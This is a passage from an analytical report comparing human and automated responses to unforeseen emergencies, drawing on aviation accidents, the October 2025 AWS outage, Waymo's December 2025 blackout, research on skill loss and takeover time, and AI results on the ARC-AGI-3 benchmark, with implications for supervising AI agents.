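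How Auto GCAS shares control with the pilot may matter as much as its speed. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system must activate only when necessary. It waits until the last moment, by which time a capable pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. It therefore seldom competes with a pilot who is flying well, and a conflict like the one over Lake Constance is unlikely. This approach only works for emergencies in which one standard manoeuvre is nearly always right. Pulling up is a good response to approaching ground, but there may be no equivalent for a misbehaving AI agent, since even shutting it down can leave a job dangerously half-finished.

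### An aircraft lands itself

Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport and land a small aircraft without help from a pilot. The company designed it mainly for passengers whose pilot has collapsed. It landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that two pilots were on board and neither was incapacitated.

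The system engaged automatically when the air in the cabin became too thin, according to an operator statement quoted by The Air Current. It flew the plane to an airport near Denver and broadcast its position and the message "pilot incapacitation". But the pilots had put on their oxygen masks. According to FlightGlobal, the operator said the pilots "consciously elected" to leave the system in control because of challenging flight conditions.

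Autoland's pressure reading was correct, but the software could not detect that the pilots were awake, so it wrongly treated thin air and an absence of action as incapacity. The message could have misled controllers, who, according to the FAA statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), had also lost contact with the aircraft. But this was the safer mistake, because a system that waited for proof of unconsciousness might wait too long. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Crash That Prompted Panic, Killed 4* describes an aircraft whose pilot probably did become incapacitated while climbing. Its ordinary autopilot flew on until it could no longer keep control. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, said that pilots at 30,000 to 50,000 feet have 30 seconds to two minutes to notice a lack of oxygen and act, and much less if the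 pressure drops suddenly.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that Autoland has had only one recorded use in a real emergency, although more than 2,500 aircraft carry it. One success shows that it can work outside a test, but gives almost no information about how often it would fail. It also doesn't show that the system was better than the pilots, who might well have landed safely themselves. By letting it continue, they may have made the best use of both, since they could watch the landing and take over if necessary.

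### When the automation causes the emergency

Automatic systems did much worse when designers relied on a sensor that failed. Boeing added a program called MCAS to its 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled with its nose high. MCAS read one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

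On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS, an automatic flight control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept bringing it back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

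A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit. After several unexplained nose-down movements, the captain used switches to turn off the motor that moves the tail surface, and the crew flew on to Jakarta. None of them knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, but they didn't need to know. The switches stop the tail surface from moving on its own, whatever the cause. The crew didn't record in the aircraft's log that they had used the switches, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

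After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same problem and also used the switches. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the wheel that moves the tail surface by hand. They switched the electric motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The instruction was right in principle but depended on conditions that this crew didn't have.

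The NTSB criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and counter it. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail movement alone, without the other warnings that a bad sensor produces. In the Lion Air cockpit, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing had in effect relied on pilots as a safeguard without testing their response in a realistic emergency. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Comparing the two sensors would have stopped the original failure without anyone having to diagnose it. The SEC suggested a similar check for Knight Capital, comparing the orders entering and leaving its router.

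Qantas flight 72 shows that extra sensors don't always solve the problem. On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units started sending brief false readings. The flight computers were designed to filter out such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that this filter failed if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers then accepted the false value and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, many of them when they hit the ceiling.

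The captain pulled the aircraft's nose back up, and did so again when it dropped a few minutes later. The crew landed at the nearest suitable airport while their displays still showed false warnings. They could not have found the cause in the air, but they only had to know that an aircraft in level flight shouldn't dive. For a moment the computers did not respond to the captain's controls, so a person who correctly distrusts a machine also needs a way to overrule it.

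According to the ATSB, this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. The same protections presumably prevented some real stalls during those hours, so a single failure doesn't show that pilots would be safer without them.

### Failures nobody had written a procedure for

United flight 232 is probably the best evidence in aviation for human improvisation. On July 19, 1989, the DC-10's tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. Without hydraulic pressure, the pilots couldn't move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The designers had considered losing all three systems so unlikely that there was no procedure for it.

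The pilots found they could turn by giving one wing engine more power than the other, and roughly control the descent by changing the power of both. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward to work the throttles. After 44 minutes the crew reached the runway at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

The NTSB wrote that the crew's performance was "highly commendable and greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". It also had other pilots try the same task in a simulator, and concluded that crews could not train to land safely on a runway under those conditions. Luck evidently played a part, but no automatic system on the aircraft could have helped.

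Even here the crew had some help from an earlier failure. In 1985 a Japan Air Lines 747 lost all its hydraulics and crashed, killing 520 people. The designers hadn't prepared for the emergency Fitch's crew faced, but Fitch, one of the four men in the cockpit, later said he had wondered whether a pilot could control an airliner with its engines alone, and had practised it in a simulator.

NASA engineers then wrote software to do what the pilots had improvised. It adjusted the engines many times a minute to hold a path the pilot chose, and in August 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, a close relative of the DC-10. The software never came into regular airline use, but within about six years of the accident, a computer could control a plane this way more smoothly than four experienced pilots, who had barely managed it. So a human advantage in novel emergencies can be temporary, since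 engineers can often automate a response once people have found it.

Qantas flight 32 ended better, and its crew was less desperate. On November 4, 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 exploded minutes after take-off from Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris cut hundreds of wires and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and braking systems. The aircraft's monitoring computer displayed one fault after another, each with its own checklist, and the ATSB reports that the crew took about 50 minutes to work through them.

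Designers had foreseen most of these faults separately, but not so many at once. Some checklists called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew decided against it because they couldn't be sure the damaged fuel system was safe to use. When they entered the damage into the program that calculates landing distance, it returned no answer. They revised the inputs, and the program calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway left. They landed nearly two hours after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

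The crew had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three, because two senior captains were on board to carry out checks. The aircraft was still flyable, so they could circle near Singapore while they thought. The computer found most of the faults and kept the damaged aircraft stable, while the pilots judged which of its instructions still made sense. Their judgment would have been of little use if the same damage had left them only 40 seconds.

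### Less than a minute of bad readings

The pilots of Air France flight 447 did no better than the autopilot when they had to take over from it. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on their Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot switched itself off. The designers had foreseen bad speed readings and had decided that the pilots should take control when they occurred.

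The pilots only needed to keep the nose and engine power about where they were, and the aircraft would have flown on until the ice cleared, which took less than a minute. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and he mostly kept pulling. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people died.

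France's investigators, the BEA, described how the crew's failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their teamwork worsened each other until there was a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The stall alarm added to the problem. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the alarm started again. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

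In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues suggest that a long period without major accidents had led the industry to underestimate the danger of iced speed sensors. They propose a familiar division of labour, in which AI watches for anomalies and people supply judgment and creativity when something unexpected happens. Flight 447 is a difficult case for this plan because the automatic system detected the anomaly at once and passed it to the pilots, who turned a brief sensor fault into a stall.

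When a sensor fails, people are therefore the better choice only if they have some other way to know what is happening. On flight 72 the captain could feel the aircraft diving, but the pilots of flight 447 were flying in cloud at night and came to distrust instruments that were mostly working. Airbus has since given its automatic systems another source of information too, with backups that can estimate airspeed from other measurements, including the angle of the wing, when a tube is blocked.

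The crew's lack of recent practice at flying by hand may also have contributed (the next section covers how automation erodes skill), but simulator experiments suggest that surprise is a problem even for well-practiced pilots.

### The same emergency without the cue

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies that every airline pilot practises: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both in the form they knew from training and in one they didn't expect.

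The pilots mostly gave the right response, and all behaved much alike, when an emergency arrived as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it arrived unexpectedly. They all knew the procedures, so they probably had trouble recognising which one they needed. Pilots who practise stalls usually know that the next exercise is a stall, so they learn the response without having to diagnose the problem first.

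Annemarie Landman and colleagues distinguish startle from surprise, which pilots often confuse. Startle is a brief reflex, such as flinching at a bang. Surprise comes from discovering that events don't match what one believed, and it lasts until one finds a better explanation. In a 2017 experiment, they had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when the pilots expected it and once when they didn't. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them.

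In a second experiment, published in 2018, one group of pilots practised varied control problems in an unpredictable order, and another practised a predictable series. The first group did better in a later test that surprised them. Training can evidently reduce the effect, as the firefighting research also suggests.

These experiments were small, and they may understate the problem because simulators are less frightening than real emergencies. They also tested only situational surprises, since every pilot had a procedure for a stall. If an unexpected version of a known emergency makes pilots' responses erratic, there is little reason to expect steadier responses in an emergency that nobody had conceived of. The crew of flight 232 did respond steadily to one, but they had 44 minutes to experiment. Neither research team gave an automatic system the same tasks, so their results don't show whether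 it would have done better than the pilots.

### The rescues that leave no file

Accidents give a biased picture of pilots because a successful rescue often looks like an ordinary flight. Before flight 447, other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings to ice and flown on safely. Almost nobody has heard of them, and investigators studied their flights only because a later crew failed. The Lion Air crew that switched off the tail motor would also have remained unknown if the aircraft hadn't crashed the next morning.

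Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, estimated how often crews manage aircraft malfunctions. Trained observers who sat in the cockpit on normal flights had found that crews did so on about 20% of them. The NASA team applied this rate to the world's 244 million airline departures from 2007 to 2016, which gives about 49 million flights. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80% of those, as analysts often say, it contributed to about 310. Crews therefore managed a malfunction on roughly 157,000 flights for every accident to which human error contributed.

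The comparison is a useful corrective, but it doesn't measure how many lives pilots save. Most malfunctions are minor, and a crew that resets a faulty display has not prevented a crash. Many others have a checklist, so the crew doesn't have to improvise. The 20% figure comes from a sample of observed flights, and the calculation applies it to airlines and aircraft that may differ from those in the sample. The comparison does show that pilots constantly do work that accident reports leave out, and that a designer who removed pilots would need something else to do that work.

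No one investigates most of the flights on which stall protection gently lowers the nose or an autopilot compensates for a failing part, so automatic systems, like pilots, have many successes that go unnoticed. Comparisons of famous human rescues with famous automation failures therefore rely on unusual events for both. A fair comparison would test pilots and automatic systems on the same large set of emergencies, including unremarkable ones, and nobody seems to have done this for a whole flight.

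### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Software engineers usually have more time than pilots, which changes what they can contribute. Late on October 19, 2025, an automatic system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, deleted the internet addresses of one of its main databases in Virginia. Thousands of websites and apps failed over the following hours. Amazon's summary of the disruption explains how it happened.

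Programs called Enactors keep the database's address list up to date by applying a series of plans. Several run independently, so if one fails, the others can continue. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still applying an old plan, another finished applying a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with the old one. It had checked earlier that its plan was current, but that was no longer true. The other Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address disappeared. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

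The redundant parts caused this failure by interfering with each other, although redundancy usually protects a system when one part fails. All of them were working, though one was slow. AWS called it a latent defect. The failure came from a combination of individually familiar conditions, of the kind Epstein describes.

Engineers identified the address problem after about 50 minutes. They had restored the addresses by hand by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. But the database outage had broken another system, which manages the physical servers that run customers' programs. That system had lost contact with so many servers that its attempts to reconnect timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS says there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers tried several approaches, then cleared the queue by limiting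 the incoming work and restarting selected machines. The system had regained contact with all its servers by 5:28 a.m.

This is real improvisation, and it succeeded under conditions much like those on Qantas flight 32. The engineers had hours, they knew the system well, and no physical accident was imminent. The delay still harmed their customers. A machine with a suitable prewritten response could have restored the addresses in seconds, but the designers would have had to foresee the fault, and then they would presumably have fixed it.

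A third problem followed that morning, with the automatic checks AWS uses to take unhealthy equipment out of service. Network settings were reaching new servers late, so the checks kept marking working equipment as failed, removing it and then bringing it back. As on flight 72, a protective system was responding correctly to false readings. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic removal, and the healthy equipment returned to service. They turned automatic removal back on in the afternoon, after the rest of the system had recovered.

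AWS then disabled the address-updating automation worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protections. It also said it would limit how much capacity the automatic checks could remove at once. The software can apply such a limit without verifying its readings, and the limit would keep more of the service running while an engineer checks them.

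## What happens to people who are called in only when something fails?

The engineers who repaired Amazon's outage knew its systems well because they worked on them every day. Under the response-first proposal, AI would do more of the everyday work and people would step in mainly when it failed. Their success would depend on how much they still knew about the system and how many failures they had to handle at once.

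### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating factories, power plants and cockpits can make the work left to people harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over in abnormal conditions. Those are the cases the designers found hardest to specify.

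An operator who seldom runs the process by hand gets worse at it. An expert can move a plant to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around its target. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. He then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections.

Knowledge also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

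Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. A takeover also usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running.

Careful monitoring is unlikely to solve this, because people are bad at it. Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

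Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. She also called people impressive problem solvers when they had time, which fits the record of Qantas flight 32 and the Amazon engineers. Much of her case was based on reasoning rather than measurement, but researchers have since tested parts of it.

### More automation, worse recovery

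Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divide the work automation can do into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when the system does more of the work at one stage or takes over a later one. Hospital software that only flags an abnormal symptom, for example, is less automated than software that also picks the treatment.

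Scores from −1 to +1 measure how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation. While the automation worked, more of it generally meant better performance, with an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation meant worse performance, with an average of −0.34 across nine. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, though less consistently.

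The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this shift, the figure for recovery was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of what is happening. But only six experiments included the shift, and not all of them measured recovery, so the figure could easily change with more data.

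The figures also measure only how consistent the pattern was, so people's recovery may have been slightly or disastrously worse. Most of the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They did not find the trade-off in their own research with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Professionals may have habits for keeping track of a process that students haven't learned.

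The objection is a good reason not to apply the figures directly to an AI company's staff. But the problem probably remains with agents, which choose and carry out long series of actions by themselves. The experiments were also short, so they mostly tested whether people had lost track of the situation. They could hardly detect the slower loss of skill that Bainbridge also described.

### How long a takeover takes

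*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of 129 experiments in which drivers had to take control from a car that was driving itself. After an alert or the appearance of a hazard, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button. A car at motorway speed covers about 80 metres in that time.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, but much of this range reflects how long drivers had. Those who took nearly 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover.

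The average of under three seconds measures only how soon drivers did something. In some experiments, drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. The averages also left out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the experiments took place in simulators. Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review which concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully.

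Someone who takes over from an AI agent usually has more to reconstruct than a driver, who can look up and see the road. An engineer whose agent has been working for six hours may have to read hundreds of logged actions before she knows which files it changed and why. Nobody seems to have collected takeover times for this job on a similar scale, but the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves is probably a better guess than three seconds.

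### Which skills fade

Skill loss takes longer, and it affects some abilities much more than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues taught people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental work such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

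Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. Their control of the aircraft was mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the flying aids off.

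The pilots were weaker at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them had kept practicing. When they had to do it, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on five of 32 occasions, and by an average of 4,686 feet on those five. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without the computer must hold a picture of the flight in their heads: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

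The researchers had also secretly switched off the system that announces instrument failures. Pilots had more trouble noticing and confirming these failures themselves than flying by hand. One of the failures was a blocked airspeed system, much like the fault that preceded the crash of Air France flight 447.

Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' minds had wandered from the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered less under automation tended to do better on the mental tasks. This might mean that paying attention preserves the skill, or that people who are better at the task find it easier to pay attention.

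The study was small, and it didn't test the same pilots before they had worked with automation. Its results are still worrying for AI oversight. The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well, but people responding to an AI failure seldom need anything like those skills. They need to notice that something is wrong, work out what state the system is in and decide what to do next, and the pilots had become worse at these tasks.

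*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. It compares examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

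| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is consistent with deskilling, and many news reports treated it that way. But the last row suggests that something else changed too, because even with AI's help the doctors found adenomas less often than they had alone a few months earlier. The total number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seeing healthier patients.

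Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill, given that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A change of habit is more plausible, since doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may have searched less carefully without that help. This study can't distinguish between these explanations, but a randomised trial could.

Software engineers' work is changing most like this. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The study used a chat assistant and a short session. Because the developers were learning a skill rather than losing one, the result bears most directly on Bainbridge's worry about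 the next generation.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for several hundred sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in.

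This is a hopeful sign, because someone who interrupts an agent must be paying it some attention. But an agent that works without approvals also gives people more to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether they stopped the mistakes that mattered. A more useful experiment, which neither study ran, would take people who had supervised agents for a year, break something the agents had built, and time the repair.

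### When every agent calls at once

Even a responder in perfect practice can handle only one call at a time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each needs a person for three minutes once every ten hours. That makes 3,000 minutes of work in a ten-hour day, enough to keep five people busy. If the company employs ten people and the calls come at random, a standard formula for call centres implies that only about 4% of calls will have to wait.

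Then something confuses all 1,000 agents at once. The ten people need five hours to clear the queue, and the average agent waits about two and a half hours.

| Responders | Time each spends on calls, ordinary day | Calls each handles, ordinary day | Time to clear 1,000 calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 200 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 50% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 50 | 10% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 200 | 2.5% | 5 | 15 minutes |

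Hiring more people shortens the queue but worsens the problem Bainbridge described. With 200 responders, each would get five calls a day and spend the remaining nine and three-quarter hours waiting. The company could give them other work, but they would know less about the agents when calls came.

The failures that the response-first proposal is meant to handle are especially likely to come in clusters. Engineers can find and fix faults that recur in individual agents, so the remaining problems will include events that affect every agent at once, such as a power cut, a redesigned payment system or a new kind of attack. Copies of one AI model also share its weaknesses, so if one copy mishandles an input, the others probably will too. A novel failure can still affect a single agent, but a company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will have far too few people when many agents fail from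 the same cause.

This happened with driverless taxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

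Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's transport regulator. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. their requests rose far above normal, and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or call them back.

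Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since the whole city was congested. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself.

The cars could therefore do most of this work, but many stood in the road waiting for a human check. Waymo had introduced the check out of caution when it had few cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is about one operator for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on a normal day.

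The outage also overloaded the people who had to deal with the stalled cars. According to the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers, already taking 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the hotline's slow answers, too, on the surge in requests from the cars.

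A simple queue calculation leaves out two more complications. First, some taxis were blocking others, as a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out. Operators may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately. Second, the same failure can affect both the machines and the people who respond to it. The power had also failed at some of Waymo's own buildings, and from about 3 p.m. the company was already bringing cars back for that reason.

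Waymo told the regulator that the circumstances had presented "a novel challenge". The city disagreed, and it had the better argument, because power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen in San Francisco, even if nobody knows when. There had also been a warning the previous June, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. In this report's terms, the outage was a situational surprise, and it still overwhelmed the responders.

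Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's director of product management said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the invented example, a person would answer the question once, which would take three minutes instead of the 3,000 needed to answer it a thousand times.

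This is a much better fix than hiring hundreds of operators, but it is mostly anticipation, because engineers have to build the message before the event it describes. It won't help in an emergency that no message covers, and if somebody sends the whole fleet a wrong instruction, every car will make the same mistake.

### Keeping responders ready

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. For an AI company, this could mean that engineers write some of the code themselves, or investigate some routine faults before they see the agent's diagnosis. Onnasch's results and Casner's finding that pilots' minds wandered suggest that people stay more alert when they choose the actions. In the Polish study, though, the doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, so if they did lose skill, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent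 it.

Where the AI is better at the job, having people do it by hand also means doing it worse. A hospital can't easily justify examining some patients by a worse method to keep its doctors in practice. Asking people to check everything the AI does may be no better. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

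Drills let people practice without putting real patients or customers at risk. The military depends on them because, as MITRE (2021) points out in a review of skill-retention research, soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Even one rehearsal can help, as it did for the drivers who took control a second faster on their second attempt, though part of that gain probably came from knowing what to expect.

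How often people need to practise depends on the skill. US pilots are allowed to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but after six months they are no longer allowed to fly on instruments, which takes more mental work. An AI company could set similar limits, so that nobody is on call for an agent system they haven't worked on or rehearsed with for, say, three months. Any interval will be a guess until somebody measures how fast these skills fade.

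Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. She thought it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to act intelligently. Emergency services face the same difficulty when they train for unexpected events.

Companies should also practice handling many calls at once. Exercises usually give one team one problem, which wouldn't have exposed the weakness in San Francisco. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as fleets grow, and to require that companies test those plans in exercises with city agencies. Since July 2026, a California law has required driverless-car companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Regulators could test this by placing 30 calls at once, though a prompt answer helps an ambulance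 only if the operator can then move the car.

The most demanding test is to switch the AI off. An organisation could do this for a planned period, on both busy and quiet days, and record how long people take to get the work under control, how many errors they make, and how many of them have done it before. Casner's experiment was a small version of this, and it revealed weaknesses that years of normal flights had not made obvious. There is much less evidence that such tests improve responses in real emergencies, and no study seems to have compared organisations that run them with organisations that don't.

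Some systems can't realistically return to manual work. Waymo couldn't have found 829 drivers on a Saturday evening and got them to the cars through blocked streets. Bainbridge thought that when shutting a process down is simple and cheap, a machine should do it automatically. One taxi can stop safely almost anywhere, but several hundred that stop wherever they are can close a city's roads. A company with such a system needs to test whether all its machines can stop at once without blocking the people who come to help.

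## Can AI systems now improvise in situations they have not met before?

If people lose some of their ability to respond when AI does the everyday work, it matters a great deal whether AI can respond too. The usual view is that it can't, at least when an event is truly new. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) take this view of power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They argue that AI can cope with variation that resembles its training data, but that in a crisis it "struggles with genuinely novel situations" and may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They would let AI balance the load on a power grid by itself, because people are too slow, but in a crisis they would put people in command, setting the goals and limits within which any AI works.

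Sharma and Pursiainen expect stress and too much information to impair people's judgment. They still want people in command, partly so that someone is accountable, and that reason would hold even if AI improvised brilliantly. But whether AI struggles with novelty depends on how current systems behave, and their behaviour changed a lot during 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small computer games that test whether a player can cope with something unfamiliar (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. It has to work out the rules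 and what counts as winning by trying things, and then win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoided similarities to existing video games. They also checked whether one short program could solve two of the games, which would have meant the second wasn't really new. Anyone can play 25 of the games, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private so developers can't train models on them.

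The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If people need 10 moves for a level and an AI needs 100, its efficiency is one tenth. The foundation squares that, so the AI scores 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a player who finished only the first level, in as many moves as people need, would score one fifteenth, or about 7%.

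In March the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, so it must have failed even the introductory level of most games or finished it very slowly. The best score on the foundation's results page was still only 7.8% in early July but reached 30% later that month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
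| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to reach 100%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's announcement of its results. Models from other companies also score near the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

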